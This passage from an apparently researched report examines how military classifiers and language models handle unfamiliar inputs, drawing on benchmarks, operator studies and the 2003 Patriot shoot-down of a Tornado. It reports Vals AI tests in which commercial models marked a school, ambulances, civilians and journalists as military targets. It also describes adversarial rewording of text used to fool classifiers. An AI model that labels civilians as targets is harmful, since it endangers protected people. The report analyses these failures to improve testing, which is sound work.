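A report about a hacked computer network belongs under none of the four subjects, so the sorter should reject it. But a report in Ukrainian about a broken truck should still be labeled "maintenance", even if the model has seen only English. Dialect and jargon cause the same difficulty but are harder to notice. In an aviation unit, "the bird is down" may mean that a helicopter needs repair, and a sorter trained on infantry reports could file the message under enemy activity.

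Transcription and translation can also introduce errors into text before it reaches a classifier. Speech-recognition software may turn a noisy radio call into a transcript with half the words missing or wrong, but the wrong words are usually real words, so the transcript can pass for ordinary text. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, discussed an Associated Press investigation into the war in Gaza on Democracy Now! She said that software had confused "payment" with "payload" in an intercepted Arabic message, and that people ended up on a targeting list. Her account is second-hand, but it illustrates how any rejection rule placed after a translator could receive a fluent sentence about a payload and have no basis for rejecting it.

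### Rejection scores on news headlines and reviews

In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) compared eight scores that developers can add to a finished classifier without retraining it. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to sort news headlines into seven topics, and measured how well each score separated new headlines on those topics from several kinds of unfamiliar text. The best score, nearest neighbours, measures how far a text's features lie from those of the closest training examples.

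The table gives the AUROC for three of the eight scores:

| Unfamiliar text | Highest softmax probability | Energy score | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines on ten hidden topics | 0.742 | 0.776 | 0.801 |
| Tweets on similar topics | 0.748 | 0.848 | 0.929 |
| Short sentences from film reviews | 0.842 | 0.926 | 0.964 |
| Texts in nine other languages | 0.951 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Scrambled headlines on the seven known topics | 0.590 | 0.601 | 0.676 |

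Headlines on hidden topics are the closest equivalent to reports of a new kind of weapon. The best score ranked a headline on a known topic above one on a hidden topic in only about four out of five pairs. The classifier also named the topic correctly for only 82.4% of headlines on known topics, so an analyst would have had to deal with mistakes on familiar topics too.

Foreign languages were easy to detect because the network had learned mostly from English. The test excluded languages that don't use the Latin alphabet and did not cover dialects. Many armies would prefer a multilingual model, but such a model probably represents a Spanish sports story much like an English one. It could then name the topic correctly, but its features would be less useful for detecting that the language was new.

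For the scrambled headlines, the researchers drew words at random from each topic's vocabulary and kept the original headline lengths. The network mostly failed to detect that the results were nonsense, which a person would see at once. Baran and colleagues conclude that it still treats a text much like an unordered bag of words. A badly damaged transcript could therefore pass a rejection rule as long as its vocabulary suited the subject. Milder damage would probably be even harder to detect.

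In a second set of tests, the researchers trained the network on online discussions of one subject (computers, politics or sport) and used the other two as unfamiliar text. ViM, the best score in these tests, combines the features with the raw scores and had an AUROC between 0.973 and 0.986. These subjects are further apart than neighbouring news topics. The posts also averaged over 200 words, compared with about ten for the headlines, which are more like short tactical messages.

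The benchmark also includes a case where rejection may be the wrong response. The researchers trained the network to tell positive from negative film reviews, then showed it customer reviews of businesses. A complaint about a restaurant is still negative, so the classifier may have labelled it correctly, just as a military classifier may correctly label a T-72 seen from a steep angle. A high AUROC in this test means the score would reject many texts that the model might have handled. The energy score beat the softmax baseline on new topics but did slightly worse in nearly all the review tests.

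These figures are now dated. The researchers used one network, left every method at its recommended settings, and proposed testing larger language models next. Newer networks should produce better features, but the order of difficulty may well stay the same, because a neighbouring topic shares more vocabulary with the known topics than a foreign language does.

### Reworded text

An enemy can reword a message to make a classifier mislabel it. Chiang and Lee (2022) asked in *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification* whether such text is unfamiliar to the network in the same way as text on a new subject.

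Chiang and Lee used two collections of film reviews and one of news articles, with each serving as unfamiliar text for the others. They also used a set of restaurant reviews as unfamiliar text. For adversarial text, they took examples that four automatic methods had made by replacing words with synonyms until the classifier's label changed. The methods replaced less than a quarter of the words. Chiang and Lee then drew 500 texts of each kind and scored how well each text matched the training data at each of the network's 12 layers, using a measure similar to the Mahalanobis distance.

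Text from another collection stood out from the first layer, although in some combinations it looked more familiar by the last layers. Reworded text looked ordinary until around the tenth layer and was clearly distinguishable only in the last two layers. The classifier also tended to be less confident about reworded text.

This suggests a two-stage check, which Chiang and Lee propose. The system first uses the features to remove text from outside the training data, then uses the classifier's highest probability to find reworded text among the rest. The two kinds need different treatment because a reworded message still has a correct label, and software may be able to undo the rewording and classify it, while a message on a new subject should get no label.

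Comparing vocabulary didn't work for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Reworded messages kept most of their original words, and in one pairing of datasets, film reviews were closer in vocabulary to the news training data than other news articles were. A classifier that rejects messages because of unusual words would miss both.

The experiment tested synonym swaps on networks that had not been trained to resist them. An enemy who knew about the two-stage check could look for wordings that also keep the classifier's confidence high. The results don't show which layers a developer should monitor in a much larger model, although they are evidence against relying on the last layer alone.

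### Why a threshold does not carry over to a language model

Large language models have no fixed list of subjects or vehicles. A model shown a bulldozer can answer "bulldozer" because the word is in its vocabulary. For these models, an unfamiliar input is something they never learned about, such as a drone that first appeared after the model's training data was collected. The model may still give it the name of an older drone that looks similar.

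A language model's probabilities also mean something different from a classifier's. The model writes one token at a time and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If an answer has ten tokens and each has a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 35%. A threshold of 80% would reject that answer and accept a one-token answer with a probability of 85%, even if the longer one were correct.

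Different wordings of the same answer also split the probability. For example, a model might give "T-72" 40%, "T-72 tank" 25%, "a T-72" 15% and "BMP-2" 20%. The T-72 gets 80% in total, but no single wording gets more than 40%.

Developers can get around this by asking the same question many times, grouping answers that mean the same thing, and using the largest group's share of the answers as the score. A model that makes the same mistake every time would get a perfect score. They can also make the model choose from a list, which produces one percentage per option but brings back the problem of the four-vehicle model. An armed force that rents a commercial model may not be able to see the probabilities.

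### Tests of abstention

Researchers often judge a language model by its written answers, counting how often it abstains when it should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets that include questions with no known answer, a false premise or missing information. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. Careful instructions helped but did not solve the problem.

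*HalluLens*, by Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), contains something closer to a held-out class test. The researchers ask models about things with invented names, which no model can have learned about, and count how often a model describes them as though they existed. A model should respond to an invented name in much the same way as to a real weapon that is too new for it to know. A more direct military test would use equipment first seen in public after the model's training data ended.

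Both benchmarks predate the models that Vals AI tested in late 2026, so their results are weak evidence about current products. The benchmarks also consist of general questions, and a model that abstains when asked about an invented animal may not abstain when shown a blurred photograph of a vehicle.

Testers who count a model's abstentions on unanswerable questions also need to count its unnecessary abstentions on answerable ones, which correspond to false rejections. Otherwise, a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would get a perfect score despite being useless. Testers also have to separate abstentions from refusals, which Johns and colleagues' benchmark of military law did not do.

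### The Vals AI tests on drone and satellite images

The most detailed recent evidence on commercial models and military targets comes from Vals AI, an independent evaluator in San Francisco whose customers include parts of the US government. Its *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), by Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov, appeared on 17 November. It covers 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

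Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian news report, describes an experiment in which researchers asked models to mark military targets in drone scenes that contained civilians and civilian infrastructure. The researchers used nearly 200 camera views of an artificial battlefield in eastern Ukraine, made more realistic by an image model, as well as real drone footage.

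A second experiment used real satellite photographs from 2024 and 2025 of Minab in southern Iran, where a primary school stands next to a military compound. A US strike hit the school on 28 February 2026. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that a wall had separated the two sites for years. The researchers asked for coordinates or boxes around military targets, sometimes with a limit of three. They counted the school as marked if a box covered the building or a point fell inside its outline.

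These are the rates that press reports give for plain requests:

| Model | Developer | Drone scenes: responses that marked at least one target | Minab: responses that marked the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 79% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 78% | 31% |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 78% | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 73% | Not given |
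| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 71% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 36% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | Not given | 0% |

The drone column does not give error rates because, as NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* explains, the researchers measured whether models agreed to pick targets, not whether the targets were correct. A response that boxed only a tank would count the same as one that boxed an ambulance. Some of the marks were plainly wrong, though. In published frames, Opus 5.5 boxed ambulances, medical staff and 14 separate civilians in one scene, and several models marked surrendering soldiers. According to Albeu, models also marked journalists in visible press vests.

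The Minab column is closer to an error rate because the school is a civilian building, but it covers only that one building. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, says that each model had 32 attempts and that Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22. If the attempts were independent, the model's true rate on these images probably lies between about 51% and 82%. A model that never marked the school in 32 attempts could still have a true rate of up to about 9%. The results for Sonnet 5.5, Kimi and DeepSeek are too close to rank.

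Repeating the question 32 times shows how consistent a model is on these photographs, but not how often it would mistake other schools for military buildings. Measuring that would require testing it on many schools, some near bases and some not. Some models' training data may also include news reports about the strike, which could make them more likely to recognise this site.

It is also unclear whether the Minab result concerns an unfamiliar input, because schools are common and all these models have probably learned from many pictures of them. Opus 5.5 may have labelled the building from its surroundings, much as Shaya's networks labelled vehicles from the ground around them. A loosely drawn box around the compound could also have covered the school, depending on how the researchers treated partial overlaps. Testing the same school with houses in place of the compound would help to separate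 these explanations.

OpenAI's zeros are also ambiguous. All three of its models marked the school in other versions of the Minab test, so the zeros don't establish that the models recognised it as a school. A low rate could come from correct recognition, abstention or refusal of the whole task, and distinguishing these requires reading the answers.

In a third experiment, the researchers tested refusal more directly by showing each model a series of more than 30 images. Whenever the model reported a person, the next image showed the same place after a simulated strike. GPT-6 Astra stopped cooperating in the 7th round, GPT-6.1 Sol in the 9th and Opus 5.5 in the 18th. Five models from five other developers continued to the end, Albeu reports.

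In these runs the models could usually detect the people, so a rejection rule would not have helped. One published reply from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash consists of an image number, a true-or-false field for whether a person is below, and the next place to visit. A format like this restricts a model that can name many kinds of objects to two labels, with no field for uncertainty.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had language models act as agents in a simulated conflict over several turns, counted how often they chose civilian or dual-use targets, and estimated the civilian casualties those choices implied. This measures a model's decisions within a scenario, but the Minab test also depends on whether the model can tell from a photograph what a building is.

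### How the companies replied

Anthropic spokesperson Eduardo Maia Silva called the results unacceptable and said the examples clearly broke the company's rules. He said that the company bans users who break those rules, and that current frontier systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, even in authorised settings. The company said it had started work on additional safeguards before the report appeared.

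An Anthropic spokesperson also said that the study assesses Claude's image recognition, not its competence or involvement in any real military operation. The spokesperson is right about real operations. IBTimes UK notes that the tests do not establish that any of the models contributed to the strike on the school, even though Central Command had used Claude through the Maven Smart System in the same campaign. But the study measures more than image recognition, because the rates also depend on whether the model refuses.

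OpenAI said that its rules prohibit the uses Vals simulated, that it suspends accounts that break those rules, and that it is developing further safeguards against misuse involving drones and drone software. Neither company is reported to have mentioned teaching models to mark a building as uncertain. Safeguards that block targeting requests would stop the false labels on public products, but they would not help an authorised military user who needs the model to tell a school from a barracks.

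### From public models to military tools

The Vals researchers called their work a simplified experiment. They left out US military doctrine, legal checks, current targeting procedures and human oversight, and they had no access to the versions of these models that companies adapt for government.

Those differences could change the results in either direction. A military system may combine a photograph with maps and lists of protected sites, which would make it easier to identify the school. Its instructions may also tell the model that targeting is an authorised task, so it would refuse less often and name more doubtful buildings. An analyst who checks each mark may catch the error, but only if the screen also shows the basis for the label. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on an international law blog, argues that evaluation should examine whether such systems are fit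 for purpose in the conditions where people use them. It adds that armed forces have adopted language models much faster than anyone has learned to test them for real use.

Anthropic has built its own capability tests for intelligence and targeting work. Such tests would be more useful to a military buyer if they included objects the model cannot identify and gave it credit for abstaining.

The Vals results are stronger evidence on how much a product's behaviour can change between versions. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of satellite responses, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13%. The researchers link the change at Anthropic to its January 2026 revision of the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The timing fits, but a new version also differs in its training and ability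 to read images, and Anthropic did not directly answer questions about the revision. Whatever the cause, a military user who tested abstention on one version would have to repeat the test on the next.

Jaff and Ozerov's main practical worry is indirect use. Commercial language models are still too slow to guide an attack drone in real time, but they can label large amounts of video, and developers could use those labels to train small classifiers that run on the drone itself. If the language model had labelled ambulances as military vehicles, the small classifier would learn ambulances as examples of a known class. A rejection rule would then accept an ambulance because it would resemble the classifier's training data.

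## Experiments on how operators respond to "unknown"

When a classifier outputs "unknown", a person usually makes the decision. Engineers often predict how well this will work by combining the classifier's accuracy on the inputs it accepts with people's accuracy on the rest, which they measure separately. This assumes that people judge an input the same way whether or not they know the classifier output "unknown" for it. Researchers have tested that assumption with amateurs looking for animals and with hospital clinicians, and it was wrong both times.

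### Telling people that the model has deferred

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi, Koster and colleagues asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. A model had already sorted the photographs and deferred on a few hard ones, leaving them to a person. Each participant judged 80 of the hard ones. For 20 of them, the screen showed only that the model had deferred, for 20 only the model's prediction, for 20 both, and for 20 neither.

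Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred. Guessing would have been right half the time. The researchers suspect that the message made people concentrate harder. Showing the model's prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. People relied on the prediction most when they were unsure of their own answer.

The researchers chose photographs so that the model was wrong on half of them. Where it was wrong, participants who saw only its prediction were correct 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing, compared with an average of 50.6% in the other conditions. Where it was right, seeing the prediction instead of no message raised accuracy by about five percentage points. People already tended to agree with the model on the photographs it got right, so its prediction could mislead them more than it could help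 them.

This bears on whether a military screen should display "unknown" or "unknown, possibly T-72". The Serengeti model's uncertainty was between two answers, one of which had to be correct. If a classifier can only choose from four armoured vehicles and the object is a bulldozer, every guess is wrong, so the 41.9% figure is more relevant. Bondi and colleagues caution that their results probably won't hold for every dataset or level of expertise.

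Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found a less welcome effect among 259 clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and chose treatments for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which can occur together. Each did three cases without AI and then six with it. For half the participants, the AI showed all its predictions. For the others, it withheld predictions likely to mislead and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers only the diagnoses on which the AI deferred or would have deferred.

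| | No AI | AI shows bad predictions | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferral removed the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed ones. Clinicians may have read "defers" as "found nothing", even though they had to tick a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". They may also have thought more about the diagnoses still on the screen. An operator whose display names three vehicles and marks a fourth "unknown" could likewise give the fourth too little attention.

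The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may account for some of the rise in missed treatments, which was almost the same in both AI groups. The comparison between the two groups doesn't have this problem, because the researchers assigned people to them at random. The deferral rule was also better than any rejection rule in the field could be, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones.

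Experience with decision-support software seemed to help. Deferral raised missed treatments by 2 percentage points among the 78 clinicians who had used such software at work, compared with 13 points among the rest. But the experienced group was older and included more physicians, so software experience may not be the cause.

### Trusting a label too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead people to act on a wrong output, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice when it should be trusted. Automation bias makes a false acceptance more dangerous because the operator who might have caught the error believes the label.

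Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

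People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. Describing the AI as well tested raised the rate of switching by under two percentage points, while making the aircraft harder to see raised it by 3.5.

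Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, barely better than guessing. Someone who can't do a task loses little by taking advice, so participants who switched their answers in this experiment were not always showing bias.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. On the easier aircraft, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of rounds and the comparison group in 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was correct. In a statistical model limited to rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

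The cadets had also done better during practice, with 77% correct against 52%. The difference in following wrong advice remained when the researchers adjusted for this. The surveys took place in 2022 and 2025, before and after chatbots became common, and the researchers could not adjust for that gap. Cadets switched more often when the adviser was described as well tested, in 8.5% of rounds against 4.6% otherwise, whereas the matched public hardly responded to the description.

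Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and treat this as algorithm aversion. The number of rounds they analysed, 516, looks too high. Each cadet did five easy rounds, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 519 easy rounds with advice for the whole group. The paper therefore seems to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, although it describes a narrower selection. A cadet who was right and kept the same answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice.

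Neither experiment gave participants an "unknown". The closest was a control condition in which participants heard that their team couldn't reach them, but they had no chance to revise their answer afterward. The results show how people treat advice that may be a false acceptance, but not how they treat a rejection.

### Soldiers with an uncertain threat display

Software can also display how uncertain a label is instead of withholding it. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) tested this in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* with 36 active-duty US soldiers, 29 of whom were included in the analysis. In virtual reality, a soldier walked towards the participant, who had to identify him as friend or enemy by his camouflage pattern while also watching nearby windows for a civilian.

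A box always surrounded the approaching soldier. In two of the three conditions, the estimated probability that the soldier was an enemy appeared above the box, either as a bar that filled up or as a row of ten dots. A 75% estimate would fill three quarters of the bar or eight dots. The estimate updated ten times a second and became more accurate as the soldier came closer.

Neither display made much difference to accuracy overall, but the choice of display did change the kind of mistake participants made about distant soldiers in unmixed camouflage. With the box alone, about 18% of their "enemy" calls were wrong, compared with 38% of their "friendly" calls. Gardony and colleagues attribute this caution about calling soldiers enemies to training against friendly fire. With the dots, the figures were 33% and 37%, so the caution nearly disappeared. Participants seem to have relied on the display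 most at long range, where it was least accurate.

The estimates of 18% and 33% have wide, overlapping margins of error, and the printed figures for the bar contradict each other. A programming error also delayed responses to distant soldiers by about a second, so the researchers did not analyse reaction times. Still, the experiment suggests that showing people uncertainty does not by itself make them careful.

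A half-filled bar also cannot show whether the doubt comes from ambiguity or novelty. A soldier from a third army, or a farmer in an old army jacket, has no correct place on a scale from friend to enemy. The display would need a separate mark for novelty.

*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* describes a way to test such marks on a commander's map. The researchers showed uncertainty about each target's identity with either a label or a dot that gives more detail when the user points at it, and ran a simulated battle that pauses for decisions. The pauses make answers easier to record but remove the time pressure.

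### Alerts that are usually false

People also start to ignore an alert that is usually false, an effect called false-alarm fatigue or "cry wolf". Dixon and colleagues reported in 2007 that automation prone to false alarms hurt people's performance on the automated task more than automation prone to misses did, and hurt their performance on a simultaneous second task at least as much. One explanation is that frequent false alarms lower trust in the whole system, so people ignore its alarms and also stop assuming that no alarm means no problem.

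The earlier example of the home range shows how this could happen with "unknown". The system there rejected 650 inputs, of which only 160 were truly unfamiliar. Suppose one operator receives all 650 in an eight-hour shift and spends 30 seconds on each:

- All rejections: 650 × 30 seconds = 19,500 seconds, or 5 hours 25 minutes
- The 490 ordinary objects: 4 hours 5 minutes
- The 160 unfamiliar objects: 1 hour 20 minutes

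The checks take up two thirds of the shift, and contacts don't arrive evenly. On average, about 81 arrive an hour, and the operator can check 120. If the rate doubles for an hour, about 42 contacts will be waiting at the end of it, and the operator will be 21 minutes behind. A vehicle at the back of the queue may have left by the time the operator checks it.

Spending only 10 seconds on each contact would cut the operator's total time to 1 hour 48 minutes but make mistakes more likely. Dismissing every "unknown" without looking takes no time and is correct in three cases out of four. An operator who makes a habit of this will usually see nothing go wrong, but will miss all 160 unfamiliar objects.

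The labels that the system does give encourage operators to stop checking them. Only about one accepted input in 234 was unfamiliar, so an operator who checked labels at random would rarely find a new object and would have good reason to stop. The same operator can therefore learn to trust the labels too much and the word "unknown" too little.

If a lower threshold rejected 2% of ordinary objects instead of 5%, the operator would have to check 196 of them instead of 490. At 30 seconds each, that would save nearly two and a half hours, but the classifier would give more than 40 unfamiliar objects a familiar name. In the new theatre, checking all 2,750 rejections at the same rate would take almost 23 hours, or full shifts for three operators.

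Bondi and colleagues' system required less human review. It deferred on about 1% of photographs, or about 1,000 images a month, which would take at most three hours to review. They compare this with 302 hours for people to review all 109,000 images, assuming ten seconds per image. However, they estimate that an easy image takes one second, and at that speed the full job would take closer to 33 hours. The saving is still large, but a buyer should ask a supplier how long people would have taken to review the easy cases.

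### From the laboratory to a trained crew

The clinicians are the closest match to trained crews in that they were professionals doing a version of their own job, and wrong predictions still cut their accuracy by 12 points. This is decent evidence that expertise doesn't remove automation bias, though it may reduce it. Physicians lost 10 points to wrong predictions, while nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who train for less time, lost 18. The difference between cadets and the public also suggests that expertise helps, but cadets are students and the aircraft task was new to them.

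Findings about how people respond to "unknown" are harder to apply to military crews. The deferral message made amateurs more accurate on photographs, but clinicians who saw a similar message missed more treatments than they had without AI. Some crews might treat "unknown" as harmless, and others might treat it as hostile, especially after an attack. No participant in these experiments faced consequences for a wrong answer comparable to killing friendly forces or letting a missile through.

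None of the experiments lasted long enough to produce the fatigue described in the workload example. Cadets identified ten aircraft in a survey that took about 12 minutes. Clinicians saw six cases with AI, and the Serengeti participants judged their 80 photographs within half an hour. The experiments also deliberately included many unfamiliar or misleading items, whereas an operator on the home range would encounter one such item in every 50 inputs.

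Time pressure varied widely. Clinicians took about two minutes per case, with no reported time limit. Soldiers in Gardony and colleagues' test answered in 3.3 seconds on average, compared with 15.7 seconds in the team's previous experiment, *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022). For the later test, the researchers had added points and a small chance that the enemy would shoot first. Such a large change from a few game-like features suggests that laboratory reaction times are a poor guide to reaction times in combat.

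Military operators often have another job at the same time. Chen and Terrence, working with the US Army Research Laboratory, simulated a vehicle in which one person was both gunner and robot operator and received imperfect target cues by touch and on a screen. *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) focuses on people who control uncrewed combat aircraft in complex missions. In such jobs, the 30 seconds spent on each "unknown" leave less time for driving, flying or shooting.

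Studies with soldiers tend to be small. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, a thesis on friendly fire, tested twelve soldiers. A group this size can reveal a large effect but can't show how often a rare error happens. Crews also work under orders, and Kahn and colleagues note that a procedure that requires people to trust the software more than it deserves would cause errors even if no individual was biased. According to Horowitz and Kahn, established practice of this kind favoured the automated settings in the 2003 Patriot shootings.

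An army could test its own crews by training the classifier without one type of vehicle, then running full-length shifts in which about one contact in 50 is that type. Half the crews would see only "unknown", and half would also see the system's best guess. The testers would record how many of these vehicles each crew noticed in the first hour and in the last.

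## Field tests, accidents and investigations

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew the right answers and the classifiers' mistakes killed no one. Accidents and field trials are better evidence of what an army needs to know, but governments have published few accounts of them. The fullest account concerns a missile-defence system that long predates deep learning.

### A Tornado over Kuwait, 2003

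Late on 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornado jets were flying back from Iraq to Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent when a US Army Patriot battery shot it down, killing both crew members. A Patriot battery is a ground unit that tracks objects by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF's inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, and the battery crew's screen showed one coming straight at them.

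Engineers had programmed Patriot to recognise such missiles by their flight profile and a few other characteristics, including the lack of an identification friend or foe (IFF) response. Military aircraft carry an IFF system that answers a radio signal with a code, but the Tornado's did not answer. The inquiry concluded that the system had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Ground crew had tested it before the flight, and there was evidence that the navigator had checked the switches at the right times.

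The Patriot battery could not check Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used alongside the encrypted Mode 4, because it had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The inquiry counted this as a contributing factor, although a fault that cut power to the aircraft's whole IFF system would presumably have disabled Mode 1 too.

The Tornado was an ordinary friendly aircraft that looked unfamiliar because of a broken part. Patriot still classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The system's criteria were based on the many such missiles available worldwide, so they were broad enough to include a jet descending to land. This was Scheirer's open-space risk in a system of programmed rules. The inquiry wanted much tighter criteria, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, also listed the "wide classification criteria" among the causes when he reported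 to Parliament. Tighter criteria might, however, have excluded a missile that Iraq had bought in secret.

Neither this summary nor the later American one describes an "unknown" output for a track like the Tornado's. Waiting could have served a similar purpose. The crew had about one minute to decide, and the inquiry judged that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the Army trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and did not focus on identifying false alarms.

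The crew could hardly ask anyone else about the track. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft without a working IFF.

The British remedies mostly concerned the aircraft and the co-ordination of flights. The officer who reviewed the inquiry added three recommendations: every aircraft should complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, the Tornado's cockpit warning should come on for every kind of IFF failure, and the forces should examine their doctrine to improve liaison and airspace co-ordination. The IFF measures make a friendly jet less likely to look unfamiliar to Patriot, and better co-ordination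 could help a battery expect it, but none of these measures changes how Patriot handles an unfamiliar aircraft.

### The American review of Patriot

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, examined Patriot's whole record in the 2003 war. Patriot units fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents, after classifying one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. Three aircrew died. In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site.

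The board nevertheless called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight engagements succeeded, the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Any rule that made Patriot slower to fire would still have had to let crews stop missiles like these.

The board criticized Patriot's operating method as suited to a heavy missile attack, not to the war in Iraq. The protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software, as they would need to do under such an attack. In Iraq, the nine missiles came amid some 41,000 coalition flights over 30 days, and the board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly to one enemy. It added that with about 60 Patriot units deployed, units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very improbable failure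 could lead to a shooting.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain flight profile is 2,000 times as common among missiles as among aircraft. If there is one missile for every ten aircraft, an object with that profile is a missile 99.5% of the time. If there are nine missiles among 41,000 flights, it is a missile only about 30% of the time. The criteria and the radar return are the same in both cases. Only the mix of traffic differs, as it does between the home range and the new theatre.

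The real figure for the Tornado was probably worse, because the nine missiles were ballistic and neither summary includes an Iraqi attack with an anti-radiation missile.

The board recommended more operator involvement, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. It also wanted the Army to fix Mode 4, which had performed poorly in many exercises before the war, and said it was puzzled that the problem had never received enough support to be fixed properly. The board's published explanation of the shootings is incomplete because the full report is classified and, according to the board, there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

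### Why an old programmed system is the main precedent

In 2003, Patriot applied rules that engineers had written, so investigators could read them, decide they were too broad and say what should replace them. A neural network has no written boundary between "missile" and "jet", so investigators would have to run thousands of test inputs through it to find where the label changes.

The accident is still the closest precedent because the same chain of events could occur however the system's classification boundary was set. The system matched a harmless object to an entry on its list of threats and displayed that threat's name to the crew. The procedure for that threat left them about a minute to respond. The same steps could follow with a learned classifier, which might also display a percentage beside the name.

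Official bodies in two countries have also published what went wrong with a military recognition system, which is rare. Their remedies apply to learned systems too. An army can limit the list of labels to those relevant to the theatre, or give the crew a reason and a means to wait. Limiting the labels is harder with a neural network, because removing "anti-radiation missile type X" from the list doesn't guarantee that the network will classify the inputs that once got that label as "unknown". It may give them a similar label instead.

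### A recogniser at a new angle, 2021

HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* reports remarks by Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson about an experimental target recogniser trained to find a single surface-to-air missile seen from an oblique angle. It did well in those conditions. When the Air Force tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence. Simpson said the low accuracy did not surprise him. He worried more that the software was "confidently wrong".

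The angle and the number of missiles had both changed, so the result can't be attributed to the angle alone. Shaya's radar experiments still make it plausible that a change in angle alone could cause a drop this large, but those networks had to identify vehicles rather than find missiles.

The account doesn't mention an "unknown" output. If the system had used a simple threshold, Chow's rule, to reject uncertain labels, it would have estimated a 10% chance of error at 90% confidence. It would then have accepted a label whenever d, the penalty for a rejection relative to the penalty for an error, was at least 0.1. The real chance of error was about 75%, so it should have accepted only when d was at least 0.75. For any d between those values, a range that covers most uses an army would have in mind, the rule would have accepted labels that it should have rejected.

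| Out of 100 labels | Expected from the confidence | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90 | 25 |
| Wrong | 10 | 75 |

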